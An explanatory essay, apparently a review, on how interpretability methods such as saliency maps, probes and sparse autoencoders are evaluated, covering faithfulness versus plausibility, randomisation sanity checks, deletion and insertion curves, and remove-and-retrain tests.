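# How AI explanation methods are evaluated, and whether stricter evaluation speeds or slows research

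## Explanation methods and what it means to test one

An explanation method is a procedure that produces an account of why a trained AI model gave an output, or of how the model computes its outputs in general. People want such methods because nobody can read a modern model like a program. Engineers choose the training procedure and the data, and training then sets millions or billions of numerical weights. A bank can inspect every weight in its loan-scoring model and still not know why the model rejected an applicant. Many authors use the terms "explainable AI" and "interpretability" interchangeably for research on this problem.

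### The main kinds of method

Feature attribution scores each part of an input, such as a word, a pixel or a box on a form, for its influence on the output. For an image, the scores make a heat map called a saliency map. A simple way to get one is to compute how much the output would change if each pixel changed slightly. LIME, which *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016) introduced, uses only the model's inputs and outputs. It makes many small changes to one input, records the model's output each time, and fits a simple model that imitates the original on similar inputs. In the paper's experiments, non-experts with LIME explanations could pick which of two classifiers would do better in the real world. Attribution takes little computation and works on almost any model. But as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) notes, the scores show which inputs matter,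 not how the model uses them. The survey adds that different attribution methods can give substantially different explanations of the same prediction.

Concept-based methods explain a model's predictions in terms of ideas a person would recognise, rather than pixels. With TCAV, the method of *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (2017), a user supplies examples of a concept and measures whether that concept affected the model's predictions. *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) illustrates this with a model that recognises doctors in photographs, where a user might want to know whether the concept "woman" made the model more or less likely to predict "doctor". A sparse autoencoder (SAE) doesn't require anyone to think of a concept first, as TCAV does. It is a small network that rewrites a model's internal activity, the numbers the model computes as it processes an input, as a combination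 of a few active features from a large dictionary. Researchers then look at the texts that activate a feature and try to name it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 138 studies of SAEs in language processing alone.

A circuit is a subset of a model's components and connections said to carry out a particular task. In one example, a small language model reads the sequence A B C A B and correctly continues with C. Researchers traced this to two components working in series. The first records at each position which symbol came just before it, so the position of C is marked "preceded by B". The second, working from the final B, finds the position with that mark and makes C more likely as the next symbol. Disabling such components damages the behaviour, which is evidence that the account is right. Circuits in larger models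 are less tidy, and according to Barez and colleagues, a circuit typically explains 60 to 80 per cent of the behaviour.

The last kind of explanation needs no extra tools, because it is the chain of thought a language model can write out before its answer. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) warns that a written explanation can be fluent, coherent and persuasive but still fail to capture the computations that influenced the output.

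### Faithfulness and plausibility

Suppose a bank trains a model on past loans and refuses any applicant whose predicted risk of default is too high. The bank doesn't know that the model relies almost entirely on postcode. One refused applicant would be approved if her address were across the river, but doubling her income would hardly change her score. The bank runs an explanation method on her refusal, and it highlights income. The loan officer is satisfied because low income is a reason a careful lender would give.

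This explanation is plausible but unfaithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) defines plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the model's reasoning process. It criticizes many papers for conflating the two. This confusion can also give good methods low scores. A faithful explanation here would highlight postcode, which the loan officer would find odd, and an evaluator who relied on the officer's opinion would mark the method down even though it had exposed a bad model.

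Lenders in the United States face this problem in practice. A lender that refuses credit must send the applicant its principal reasons, and official guidance requires these to "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) point out in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* that without this requirement, a lender could disclose an innocuous reason for a refusal that was actually based on a protected characteristic.

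Usefulness is a separate property, since a false explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a text model's answers by highlighting words. It highlights random content words when the answer is right and random punctuation marks when the answer is wrong. Users soon trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights, and their performance improves, even though every explanation they saw was false.

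### Why there is no answer key

The bank can easily test the loan model's predictions by running it on ten thousand old loans it never saw and counting how often it was wrong about who repaid. Testing the explanations is hard because the bank's records don't show the true reason for the model's output. Readers know that the reason is postcode only because this invented example stipulates it. Sokol and Vogt (2024) observe in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that predictive performance has many well-defined measures, while explanation has no agreed criteria or protocols.

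For text, researchers have had people mark the correct reasons by hand, and explanations can be scored against these marks. The marks record what a person considers a good reason, so a method that matches them has shown plausibility rather than faithfulness. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people should not judge faithfulness at all, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation.

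### Three levels of evaluation

In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) argued that the field had relied too long on researchers' intuition to recognize a good explanation. They sorted other ways to test explanations by how close each comes to real use, and later authors have widely adopted their scheme.

Application-grounded evaluation comes closest to real use, because experts do their actual jobs. Working loan officers would review real refusals, some officers with explanations and some without, and the researcher would count how many wrongful refusals each group caught. Doshi-Velez and Kim also want the explanations compared with a demanding baseline, those written by a human colleague. This kind of evaluation gives direct evidence of benefit, but it takes up the time of highly paid experts.

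A human-grounded evaluation uses lay people and a simplified task. Volunteers might see an application with its explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct, or say what the applicant would have to change to turn a refusal into an approval. Samples can be large and the cost is modest, but the results may not carry over to the bank. Sokol and Vogt cite work in which realistic trials produced very different results from simplified ones. Both of these levels rely on user studies, which are experiments or surveys in which people receive explanations and researchers record their performance or opinions.

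A functionally-grounded evaluation involves no people. A computer calculates a score from a formal definition of a good explanation. This is the cheapest option and avoids the small and biased samples that trouble experiments on people. But Speith and Langer (2023), in *A New Perspective on Evaluation Methods for Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)*, note that such a score may not show whether the explanation helps anyone. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought automatic scores most appropriate where experiments on people had already validated the general class of model. They also accepted these scores where a method is "not yet mature" or where experiments on people would be unethical.

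Their rule is that the evaluation should match the claim. An author who promises to help loan officers should test the method with loan officers, but this isn't necessary if the promise is only a faster algorithm. The three levels don't form a single scale of rigour, because the punctuation system could pass a trial with real experts on a real task without giving them any true information about the model. To test faithfulness, researchers have to rely on automatic tests, despite their problems.

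### Proxy metrics, planted answers and null baselines

A proxy metric is an automatic score that stands in for a quality nobody can measure directly. A common proxy for faithfulness is deletion, which means blanking out the feature that the explanation highlights and checking whether the model's output changes. Deletion works well in the loan example, where blanking out income barely changes the output, so the income explanation fails.

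The example no longer works if the model refuses anyone who has either a bad postcode or a large debt, and the applicant has both. Suppose the explanation highlights postcode. When postcode is blanked out, the model still refuses her because of the debt, so the explanation scores zero. When postcode is kept and everything else is blanked out, the model also refuses her, but under this test the explanation gets full marks. Researchers use both tests to measure faithfulness, and call them comprehensiveness and sufficiency respectively. Shanklin and colleagues prove that the two can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders. They trace the disagreement to the idea of faithfulness itself, which does not specify whether highlighting postcode means that the refusal depended on it or that it was enough to cause a refusal.

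Researchers can get around the missing answer key by building the data or the model themselves, so that they know the correct explanation in advance. They might generate artificial loan applications in which only postcode predicts default, or write a transparent model by hand and check whether a method recovers its rule. Lamsiyah and colleagues report an experiment with 128 planted features in which one common type of SAE recovered 98.4 per cent of them when it could use 20 at a time, but 23.4 per cent when it could use 50. Researchers couldn't measure this on an ordinary language model, because nobody has a list of its features to check against. However, a model trained on artificial data may not learn the rule planted there, and a method that succeeds on a toy model may fail on a large one.

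A score is hard to interpret without a baseline. A score of 70 out of 100 is unimpressive if a method that highlights features at random gets 68. A null baseline is a deliberately uninformative version of a method, such as one with random parts, that a real method should beat. Barez and colleagues recommend that anyone who disables a circuit to show its importance should also disable random sets of components of the same size, and they find that many papers lack adequate baselines. In a user study, the equivalent is a placebo explanation, which researchers show to a control group and which contains no real information about the model. These comparisons matter because a check has to be capable of refuting the explanation, as *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) puts it, or it will count in favour of almost anything.

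Even a sensible proxy can become less informative when researchers optimise for it, because it may stop tracking the quality it stands for. Doshi-Velez and Kim remark that once researchers have formalised a proxy, what remains is an optimisation problem, and optimisation favours whatever raises the score. For example, short explanations are usually easier to follow, so a researcher might reward methods for highlighting fewer features. The method that highlights only income would then get a perfect score on the loan model. Researchers have also long used model size as a proxy for how hard a model is to understand, but Speith and Langer cite evidence that some large models are easier to understand than smaller ones.

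### Would stricter tests speed research or slow it?

The argument for stricter evaluation is that weak tests let mistakes persist. Other researchers can spend years on a method that produces attractive pictures before anyone finds that the pictures have little to do with the model. If two laboratories report incompatible scores on examples they picked themselves, a third cannot tell which result to build on. Barez and colleagues describe similar problems in the study of model internals, and argue that the field needs common evaluation protocols before it can become "a cumulative scientific discipline".

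Stricter evaluation also has drawbacks. Barez and colleagues propose scoring every method on five separate dimensions, but concede that this could take too many resources in large studies. Strict tests may also lead researchers to abandon new ideas before they have had time to develop. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that any explanation simplifies the model and so loses information, which means it will differ from the model on some inputs. A persistent critic can therefore show that any method is unfaithful, and a pass-or-fail test would reject them all, including methods good enough for some purpose. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness instead, for particular models, tasks and inputs. This is a case for better tests, which could still be quite demanding. A strict test built on a poor proxy might also speed research up but send it in the wrong direction.

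Whether stricter evaluation speeds or slows research depends largely on what counts as progress. Progress can mean more methods, a number that is easy to count but can rise even if every new method is worthless. It can mean better results on a test that researchers trust, which matter only as far as that trust is justified. It can also mean more benefit to users, such as fewer wrongful refusals or errors that engineers find sooner. Speith and Langer describe a chain from information, to a person's understanding, to the goals for which people wanted explanations, and either step can fail. An accurate explanation may not improve its reader's understanding, and an explanation may raise trust only because the output appears to have a justification. In the studies they classified, they found no automatic measure of whether explanations served people's goals, so benefit to users is the slowest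 and most expensive kind of progress to detect. A rule that every paper must include a user study might well reduce the number of new methods and increase the number that help anyone. Two observers could then agree on the facts and still disagree about whether the rule had slowed research.

The evidence comes from cases in which someone introduced, proposed or resisted a test and other researchers responded. Each case shows a sequence of events, which is weaker evidence than a controlled comparison of research communities assigned to strict or lax standards. Nobody has run such a comparison, and much else was changing at the same time. If papers on saliency maps became rarer after a damaging test, the test might be the reason, or researchers might have moved from images to language models. A case deserves more weight if researchers said they changed course because of the test, or if someone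 ran the old and new methods side by side.

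## Saliency maps tested on randomised networks

Many saliency methods owed their popularity to convincing pictures. A heat map that highlights the bird in a photograph seems to show that the network relied on the bird. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) introduced a way to test this impression without knowing the correct explanation. A saliency map is supposed to explain one trained network, so if the map stays the same after researchers destroy what the network has learned, it cannot have been explaining that learning.

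### Random weights and shuffled labels

An image-recognition network is a stack of layers. The bottom layers respond to simple patterns, and the top layer scores each class, such as each species of bird. For the weight test, Adebayo and colleagues took a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, and drew a saliency map for a picture of a junco, a small bird. They replaced the top layer's weights with random numbers and drew the map again. They then worked downwards one block of layers at a time, and after 17 steps every weight in the network was random. In a variant, they randomised a single layer and left the others intact.

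For the label test, the researchers shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 3 might be labelled 7, and trained new networks on them. Large networks can memorise random labels, and these matched the shuffled labels on more than 95 per cent of their training images but did no better than guessing on new ones. The researchers compared the resulting maps with those from networks of the same design trained on the true labels. If a model retrained on CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses produced the same maps as before, the original maps would have explained nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

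Both tests need a measure of how similar two maps are, and much of the later argument was about which measure to use. One measure, rank correlation, ranks each map's pixels by score and compares the two rankings. It is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. Adebayo and colleagues computed it with and without the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the class. They also used the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares two pictures patch by patch, and a measure that compares the directions of their edges.

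### Which maps changed

The simplest method in the experiment was the plain gradient, which scores each pixel by how sensitive the output is to it. This method works backwards through the network from the output to the pixels. Its maps changed substantially in both tests, so it passed. GradCAM also passed. It works backwards only as far as the last layer that still has a spatial layout, and it gives a coarser map.

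Guided Backprop failed. It works like the gradient but sets negative values to zero while working backwards through the network, which gives much cleaner pictures. In the weight test its maps hardly changed, however many layers the researchers randomised. In the label test they changed somewhat, but still marked most of the digit as evidence for the answer. Guided GradCAM, which multiplies the Guided Backprop map by the GradCAM map, failed as well.

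Integrated Gradients gave a mixed result. This method adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one and multiplies the total by the difference between the two images. When the comparison kept the signs of the map's values, the rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised. It stayed high when the signs were ignored, and the bird was still visible in the map after several blocks had been randomised.

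Adebayo and colleagues showed how little a good-looking map proves by comparing the maps with the output of an edge detector, an old image-processing tool that marks sharp changes in brightness. The detector uses no model or training data, yet its pictures looked strikingly like those of Guided Backprop. They explained part of the resemblance with a very small network that slides one 3×3-pixel filter across the image. At each position a unit is either on or off, and the network's output is the sum of the active units. The gradient at a pixel is then the sum of the filter weights for those of the nine nearby units that are on. In a patch of plain sky, all nine are in the same state, so every pixel gets the same value. At the edge of a wing, some are on and some are off, so the value differs. The outline therefore appears even if the filter's weights are random.

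Methods that multiply by the image can also mislead, because a viewer can easily mistake the object's outline for the reason for the network's decision. For example, a white digit on a black background still looks like a digit after every pixel is multiplied by a random number, because the background stays at zero.

### Objections to the test

The first objection came before the full paper was published. The same team had presented *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* at a workshop earlier in 2018, and two of the inventors of Integrated Gradients replied in a short note (Sundararajan and Taly, 2018). They attributed their method's apparent failure to two choices in the analysis, which ignored the signs of the scores and counted black pixels. Those pixels always score zero when the blank image is black, and they make up nearly 80 per cent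 of a typical handwritten-digit image, so two maps agree on most pixels whatever the networks have learned. When Sundararajan and Taly counted only the other pixels, the correlation between maps dropped to about 0.4 once the top layer was random. Multiplying one digit by two unrelated sets of random numbers gives about the same figure. With signs included, the correlation fell to zero. They did not claim that the maps were trustworthy, and they agreed that people look at pictures rather than correlations. The full paper reported results with and without signs, which is why its verdict on Integrated Gradients was mixed.

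The problem was not limited to Guided Backprop. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019) tested eight methods that alter the rules of the backward computation, and seven failed. One was layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which divides the output score among the units of the layer below and repeats this layer by layer down to the pixels. A common version of LRP passes down only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix with no negative entries. Sixt and colleagues proved that, under mild conditions, a long chain of such matrices turns every input towards the same direction. The resulting maps are roughly the same except in overall strength, and that difference is usually lost when software rescales them for display. In one example, maps of a single photograph for the classes "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were almost identical.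 Only DeepLIFT, which lets positive and negative contributions influence each other, avoided the problem.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the images used in the test can make its results misleading. A handwritten-digit image contains one object, and most ImageNet photographs have one main object near the centre. A good map of the trained network should highlight that object. But a random network also responds more to the object than to an empty background, so its map may highlight the same thing. The two maps would then match because of the task, and the match could not be used to judge the method.

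Yona and Greenfeld tried to separate the two explanations by building tasks in which the trained network had to ignore part of the picture. They placed two small photographs side by side, for example an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the one from a certain group of classes. Guided Backprop and the plain gradient highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for a random one. The evidence consists of example maps judged by eye, which Adebayo and colleagues had warned against, but here the researchers knew which object the map should highlight because they had designed the task. They concluded that both methods passed the test, and that it might be too weak to tell existing methods apart.

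*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) begins with a conflict between two tests. Guided Backprop and LRP did badly on the randomisation test, but clearly beat the gradient when the researchers blurred the regions each map ranked highest and measured the drop in the network's score. Most of the researchers had helped to invent LRP, so they had a stake in the result, but anyone can check the mathematics behind their two main arguments.

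Their first argument is that noise can raise a method's score on the randomisation test. SSIM depends on how far the scores in two maps vary together, and two unrelated maps of random noise do not. A method that ignored the network and produced fresh noise each time would therefore do almost perfectly on the test. Gradients in deep networks are noisy, so some of their apparent sensitivity to the weights may be just noise.

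The second argument is that randomising from the top down leaves the lower layers intact for most of the test. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no replacement for the top layers can make the output depend on it, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank before and after randomisation. Strongly active units also tend to dominate the output even when the weights above them are random. Many networks also have skip connections, which carry signals around a layer unchanged. Binder and colleagues randomised a layer in one such network and found that the class scores still correlated strongly with the originals. Because the network's behaviour had barely changed, a faithful map should barely have changed either. They recommended using the test only to check whether randomisation has any effect on a map, and not to rank the methods that pass.

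### Two revised tests

Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the weight test. Their smooth version averages the maps for 50 slightly altered copies of an image before making the comparison, which removes much of the noise. Their efficient version replaces the comparison between maps with a measure of complexity, meaning how evenly a map's scores spread over the possible range. The result is the increase in complexity after randomising the whole network, as a fraction of the original complexity. The idea is that a network with nothing left to explain should produce a less orderly map.

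Smoothing hurt the gradient methods most and hardly affected Guided Backprop or LRP, as the argument about noise predicts. The gap between the best and worst methods shrank only a little, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another. The efficient test ranked Guided Backprop above the gradient, reversing the 2018 order. No method came first on all four combinations of network and data.

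The revised tests have faults too. Under the efficient test, random maps sometimes ranked above GradCAM or SmoothGrad, a method that averages gradients over noisy copies of the image. Hedström and colleagues also scored each test's reliability from 0 to 1 by checking whether its results stayed stable under trivial changes and shifted under drastic ones. At least one revised test scored higher than the original in all 16 settings, though often narrowly, and the highest score was 0.74.

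Only some of the 2018 conclusions have held up. Guided Backprop maps of ordinary photographs do hardly change when the network is randomised, and later theory explains why. The broader claim that such methods are independent of the model has not held up, because the maps in the espresso experiment clearly depended on it. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) therefore treats a failure as specific to a combination of method, network and task. The ranking of the gradient above Guided Backprop has the least support, because it depends on the similarity measure and the order in which layers are randomised. The cat and spaniel maps are a more serious problem for the version of LRP that produced them. Sixt and colleagues generated both from an intact network, so the objections to randomising from the top do not apply.

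### What a pass shows

A map that explains a network must change when the relevant part of the network's behaviour changes. A faithful method must therefore pass the weight test, provided that the randomisation really does alter the behaviour, so the test can expose a method that ignores the model. Passing doesn't show that a method is faithful, because an incorrect map can also change. For the bank whose loan model relies on postcode, a method could highlight income for the trained model and some other box on the form for a random one. It would pass the test while giving a false reason for every refusal. The noise-printing method passes too. Hedström and colleagues found that all ten methods they tested changed to some degree, so all ten pass if any change counts.

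### The dead salmon

Méloux and colleagues argue in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) that saliency maps were one instance of a general problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which Bennett and colleagues put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge their emotions. The standard analysis of the time reported places in the salmon's brain whose activity predicted the emotional content of the pictures. The analysis divided the brain into many small volumes and tested each one, without correcting for the number of tests. At the usual threshold, about one test in twenty gives a positive result by chance. The study contributed to a wider re-examination of statistical practice in neuroscience.

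Méloux and colleagues collect similar results for AI. Researchers have obtained plausible explanations of random networks from feature attribution, sparse autoencoders, causal analyses and probes. Causal analyses intervene on a model's components to find out what they do. Probes are small classifiers trained to detect a property, such as whether a sentence is positive, from a model's internal activity. If a probe succeeds, researchers often conclude that the model represents the property.

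The proposed remedy starts with a statistical test. A researcher applies the method to the trained network and records how well the explanation fits, for example by measuring the accuracy of a probe. The researcher then applies the same method to B random networks of the same design and counts the number, k, whose explanations fit at least as well. The p-value, which measures how surprising the result would be if training had made no difference, is (k + 1)/(B + 1). With 20 random networks, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, just under the conventional threshold of 0.05.

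Méloux and colleagues compared probes on BERT, a widely studied language model, with probes on 100 random versions of it. Probes for the sentiment of film reviews did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but the test could not distinguish them from probes on the random models at any layer. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers did significantly better than random ones. The researchers also predicted the latitude and longitude of places from another language model's activity on their names. The model's initial representations of the words, before any further layer had processed them, accounted for about 45 per cent of the variation. The trained layers improved on this slightly, and by the final layers they were clearly better than random ones.

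BERT may still contain information about sentiment despite these results. A random network passes on a scrambled version of the words it receives, and a probe can learn from them. The test measures what training added, and claims about a model usually imply that training added something. Yona and Greenfeld had made much the same point about images, where a random network still responds to the object in the picture.

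Comparison with random networks removes only the crudest errors. A deeper problem, according to Méloux and colleagues, is that several incompatible explanations often fit the same evidence. In their smallest example, a network copies its input, 0 or 1, into two units, A and B, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. The output is still correct when B is switched off, so a circuit containing only A explains the behaviour. A circuit containing only B explains it equally well, and neither explanation is simpler, because each has one unit. A researcher can test both explanations by intervening when the input is 0. Forcing A to 1 makes the network output 1, but a circuit containing only B would output 0. Forcing B to 1 rules out the circuit containing only A in the same way, which leaves the explanation that includes both units. In a large network, nobody knows in advance which interventions would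 distinguish the candidate explanations.

They conclude that researchers should treat an explanation as a statistical estimate. Researchers would state which questions about the model the explanation is meant to answer, how large the remaining error is, how much the result varies with the data and settings, and which random or altered networks it outperforms. If several explanations fit equally well, they would report them all. None of this requires retraining for methods that work on a trained model, and some of the comparisons need only one run of the network. The proposal is less strict than it first appears because it exempts exploratory work, which is meant to generate hypotheses. It also lets authors decide which of their claims count as exploratory.

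### What happened to the methods

Methods that failed the test did not disappear. RectGrad, a relative of Guided Backprop, appeared in 2019, the year after the test, and was one of the seven methods that failed in experiments by Sixt and colleagues. Hedström and colleagues still included Guided Backprop among the ten methods they compared in 2024.

*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers a theoretical defence of Guided Backprop, RectGrad and some forms of LRP. It proves that in a random network with one sufficiently large hidden layer, these methods approximately reproduce the input image, so randomising the weights should not change the map much. Zheng and colleagues infer that the maps show which information from the input the network uses, rather than how important each pixel is. They therefore accept the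 2018 finding but change the claim about what the methods do. The new claim is less useful than the old one to someone who wants to know why the network chose one class over another.

The more visible change was to the test itself. Hedström and colleagues added both of their redesigned versions to Quantus, a free software library for evaluating explanations, so running them now takes little effort. They say the original weight test is widely used but don't count the papers that report it. Binder and colleagues complained in 2022 that people often treated it as the only criterion for keeping or discarding a method, which suggests that it was influential by then, and more so than its designers had intended. Adebayo and colleagues had called their paper a stepping stone towards more rigorous evaluation "rather than a verdict on existing methods".

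## Removing the features an explanation ranks highest

Deletion, the oldest automatic test of faithfulness, directly checks whether a saliency map ranks the right pixels highest, which randomising a network's weights does not. Researchers blank out the highest-ranked pixels, and the network's output should fall quickly if the ranking is right.

### Perturbation curves

Samek, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned*, adapted the test to colour photographs from an earlier version that flipped single pixels in black-and-white images. They divided each photograph into squares of 9 by 9 pixels and replaced the squares with random values one at a time, in order of the map's scores, highest first. After each step they recorded the network's score for the class it had originally predicted. If that score goes from 0.9 to 0.5 and then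 to 0.1, the falls from the starting value are 0, 0.4 and 0.8, which average 0.4. The average fall over all steps and all images is called the area over the perturbation curve, and a larger value means a better map.

Samek and colleagues replaced 100 squares per image, or 15.7 per cent of its area, in 5,040 images from each of three collections. LRP beat gradient maps, an older method called deconvolution, and a random ordering on all three. All five researchers had helped to invent LRP. On one collection, gradient maps did worse than the random ordering. The researchers suggested that the network's gradients were unreliable on these photographs because it had been trained on a different collection.

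Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, introduced the two versions that researchers now use most. A deletion curve plots the probability of the predicted class against the fraction of pixels removed. An insertion curve starts from a blurred image and plots the probability as the original pixels return, most important first. The score is the area under the curve (AUC), which ranges from 0 to 1 because both axes do. A good map has a small area for deletion and a large one for insertion. If the probability stays at 1 until 27 per cent of the pixels have been removed and then drops to 0, the deletion score is 0.27. *Deletion and Insertion Tests in Regression Models* (2022) interprets a deletion score of 0.27 for a photograph of an albatross to mean that about 27 per cent of the pixels must be removed before the network stops recognising the albatross altogether.

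These tests need no human judgement. Petsiuk and colleagues considered this an advantage, because people may mark down a map that highlights the road beneath a car even if the network did rely on the road. The tests also take little computation, because they only require running the trained network many times.

### Unfamiliar images

Pixels can't simply be left out of an image, so researchers have to replace them with something. Petsiuk and colleagues noticed that the replacement can introduce misleading evidence. If they restored an oval region on a plain background, the network might classify it as a balloon. They used a blurred background for insertion to reduce this problem, but kept a plain colour for deletion because a good network can often identify what a small blurred patch contained.

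A network trained on intact photographs may produce a lower output for one full of grey holes because the image is unlike its training data, even if the missing pixels contained little information. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) showed how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. Their network classified 76.7 per cent of ImageNet photographs correctly, but its accuracy fell to 0.5 per cent when they removed 90 per cent of the pixels at random. New networks trained on images with the same kind of damage reached 63.5 per cent, so the damaged images still contained most of the useful information.

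The deletion test's ranking of methods also depends heavily on the filling, as Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) found in *Back to the Baseline* when they scored more than 15 attribution methods on over 2,000 ImageNet images. They proved that this happens even in a linear model, which multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results. Replacing an input with zero changes the output by the weight times the input, so the best ranking of inputs uses that product, as Integrated Gradients does. Adding noise to an input changes the output by the weight times the noise, so the best ranking uses the weight alone, as the plain gradient does. In a linear model, a zero filling also favours RISE, an attribution method that dims random parts of the image to zero. Petsiuk and colleagues proposed RISE alongside their tests.

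Insertion rankings were more stable, but because of a flaw in the test. An insertion curve starts from an image with almost no original content, and Picard and colleagues found that 80 per cent of the score accumulated while the images were still very unlike the training data. Methods therefore score well if they quickly make the image look normal. None of the existing fillings both removed information and kept the image similar to the training data. Picard and colleagues generated a filling from the network itself, which balanced the two better.

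*The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations* (2021) argued that explanations should rely only on altered inputs that resemble the training data. The reason, according to Picard and colleagues, is that a network's output on an input unlike the training data depends partly on accidents such as its random starting weights, which people do not expect an explanation to reflect.

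### Removing pixels and retraining

Hooker and colleagues proposed a test called ROAR ("remove and retrain"). They compute a saliency map for every training and test image, replace the highest-ranked pixels in each image with the average colour, train a new network from scratch on the damaged training images, and measure its accuracy on the damaged test images. Because the new network has seen such gaps throughout its training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information, so lower accuracy indicates a better ranking.

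Suppose a network recognises 92 per cent of traffic signs. Deleting the pixels that an explanation map ranks highest reduces this to 60 per cent, while deleting the same number of random pixels reduces it to 65 per cent. The map seems to have found pixels that matter more than most. But new networks trained on the two sets of damaged images reach 85 and 84 per cent respectively. Retraining has recovered 25 of the 32 points lost when the map's chosen pixels were deleted, and the new networks do about as well without those pixels as without random ones. By this test, the map's ranking was no better than chance. It appeared better at first because deleting its chosen pixels damaged the images in a way that disrupted the original network more.

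Hooker and colleagues tested 18 ways of ranking pixels on ImageNet, Birdsnap (photographs of bird species) and Food-101 (photographs of dishes). They removed the highest-ranked 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90 per cent of pixels, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the highest-ranked pixels and removes the rest. This required 540 modified datasets, and they trained five networks on each, or 2,700 in all. ROAR separated the methods clearly, but the reverse test barely did. The table gives the accuracy of the retrained networks, in per cent, when the 90 per cent of pixels that each method ranked highest were removed.

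| Ranking | ImageNet | Birdsnap | Food-101 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intact images | 76.7 | 66.7 | 84.5 |
| Random | 63.5 | 38.1 | 68.4 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 44.3 | 69.6 |
| Plain gradient | 66.8 | 56.1 | 78.4 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 60.3 | 80.9 |
| Guided Backprop | 70.4 | 59.8 | 75.7 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared (gradient) | 11.1 | 12.4 | 8.3 |
| VarGrad (gradient) | 10.4 | 9.2 | 15.7 |

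The plain gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backprop did worse than random ranking at every fraction on every dataset, except for narrow leads by Guided Backprop at 10 per cent. SmoothGrad's averaging over noisy copies did not help. On Birdsnap, removing the 90 per cent of pixels it ranked highest left accuracy at 65 per cent, almost the same as with intact images.

Two variants of SmoothGrad did far better. SmoothGrad-Squared squares the scores before averaging them, and VarGrad computes how much the scores vary between copies. If a pixel scores +3 in one copy and −3 in the next, SmoothGrad averages these to 0, while SmoothGrad-Squared gives 9.

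The signs of the scores explain part of the difference. A signed ranking puts the most negative scores last, so the pixels left after 90 per cent are removed have strongly negative scores and may contain plenty of evidence about the object. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores of single maps, which removes the signs, the three basic methods did slightly better than random ranking. The finding that they are no better than chance therefore applies to signed rankings. Squaring alone helped far less than averaging squared maps. Hooker and colleagues could not explain the larger gains, but they noticed that the two successful methods seemed to remove whole objects, while the others removed pixels spread more widely over the image.

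### A different network

ROAR retrains a network after removing the features that a saliency map ranks highest, so it measures the accuracy of a different network from the one the map explains. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that conclusions drawn from the retrained network may not hold for the original. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for comparing faithfulness tests because it changes the model itself.

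Hooker and colleagues accepted that the networks differ, but argued that if accuracy falls after retraining, the missing pixels were very likely informative to the original network too. This is reasonable, but the result is much harder to interpret when accuracy doesn't fall. Suppose the bank's loan records include each applicant's telephone area code, which reveals much the same as the postcode. The loan model uses only the postcode, and the explanation correctly ranks it highest. If the bank removes the postcode and retrains, the new model uses the area code instead and stays almost as accurate, so ROAR scores the correct explanation as if it were useless.

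Hooker and colleagues replied that testing several fractions should reveal such duplicates, because accuracy will drop sharply once all of them are removed. This doesn't solve the problem with the loan explanation, because the original model ignores the area code and a faithful explanation therefore shouldn't rank it highly.

Hooker and colleagues' demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. They generated 16 features, of which only four contained information about the label, and tested a ranking that put the 12 useless features first. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly, as it would for a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy did not fall until all 12 had been removed, and they concluded that ROAR had correctly exposed a bad ranking. But all 16 features also shared a source of noise. A linear model fitted to all of them will generally use the 12 to estimate this noise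 and subtract it from the other four, so the original model did depend on the "useless" features. ROAR identified which features contained information about the label rather than which ones the model used.

### Leaks through the shape of the gap

Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, found that a retrained network can use the position of the removed pixels as a clue. For example, a network might be trained to classify whether an object is on the left or the right of an image. A good map highlights the object, so the researchers blank it out. The retrained network can then infer the answer from the position of the blank patch, so its accuracy stays high and the map gets a poor ROAR score.

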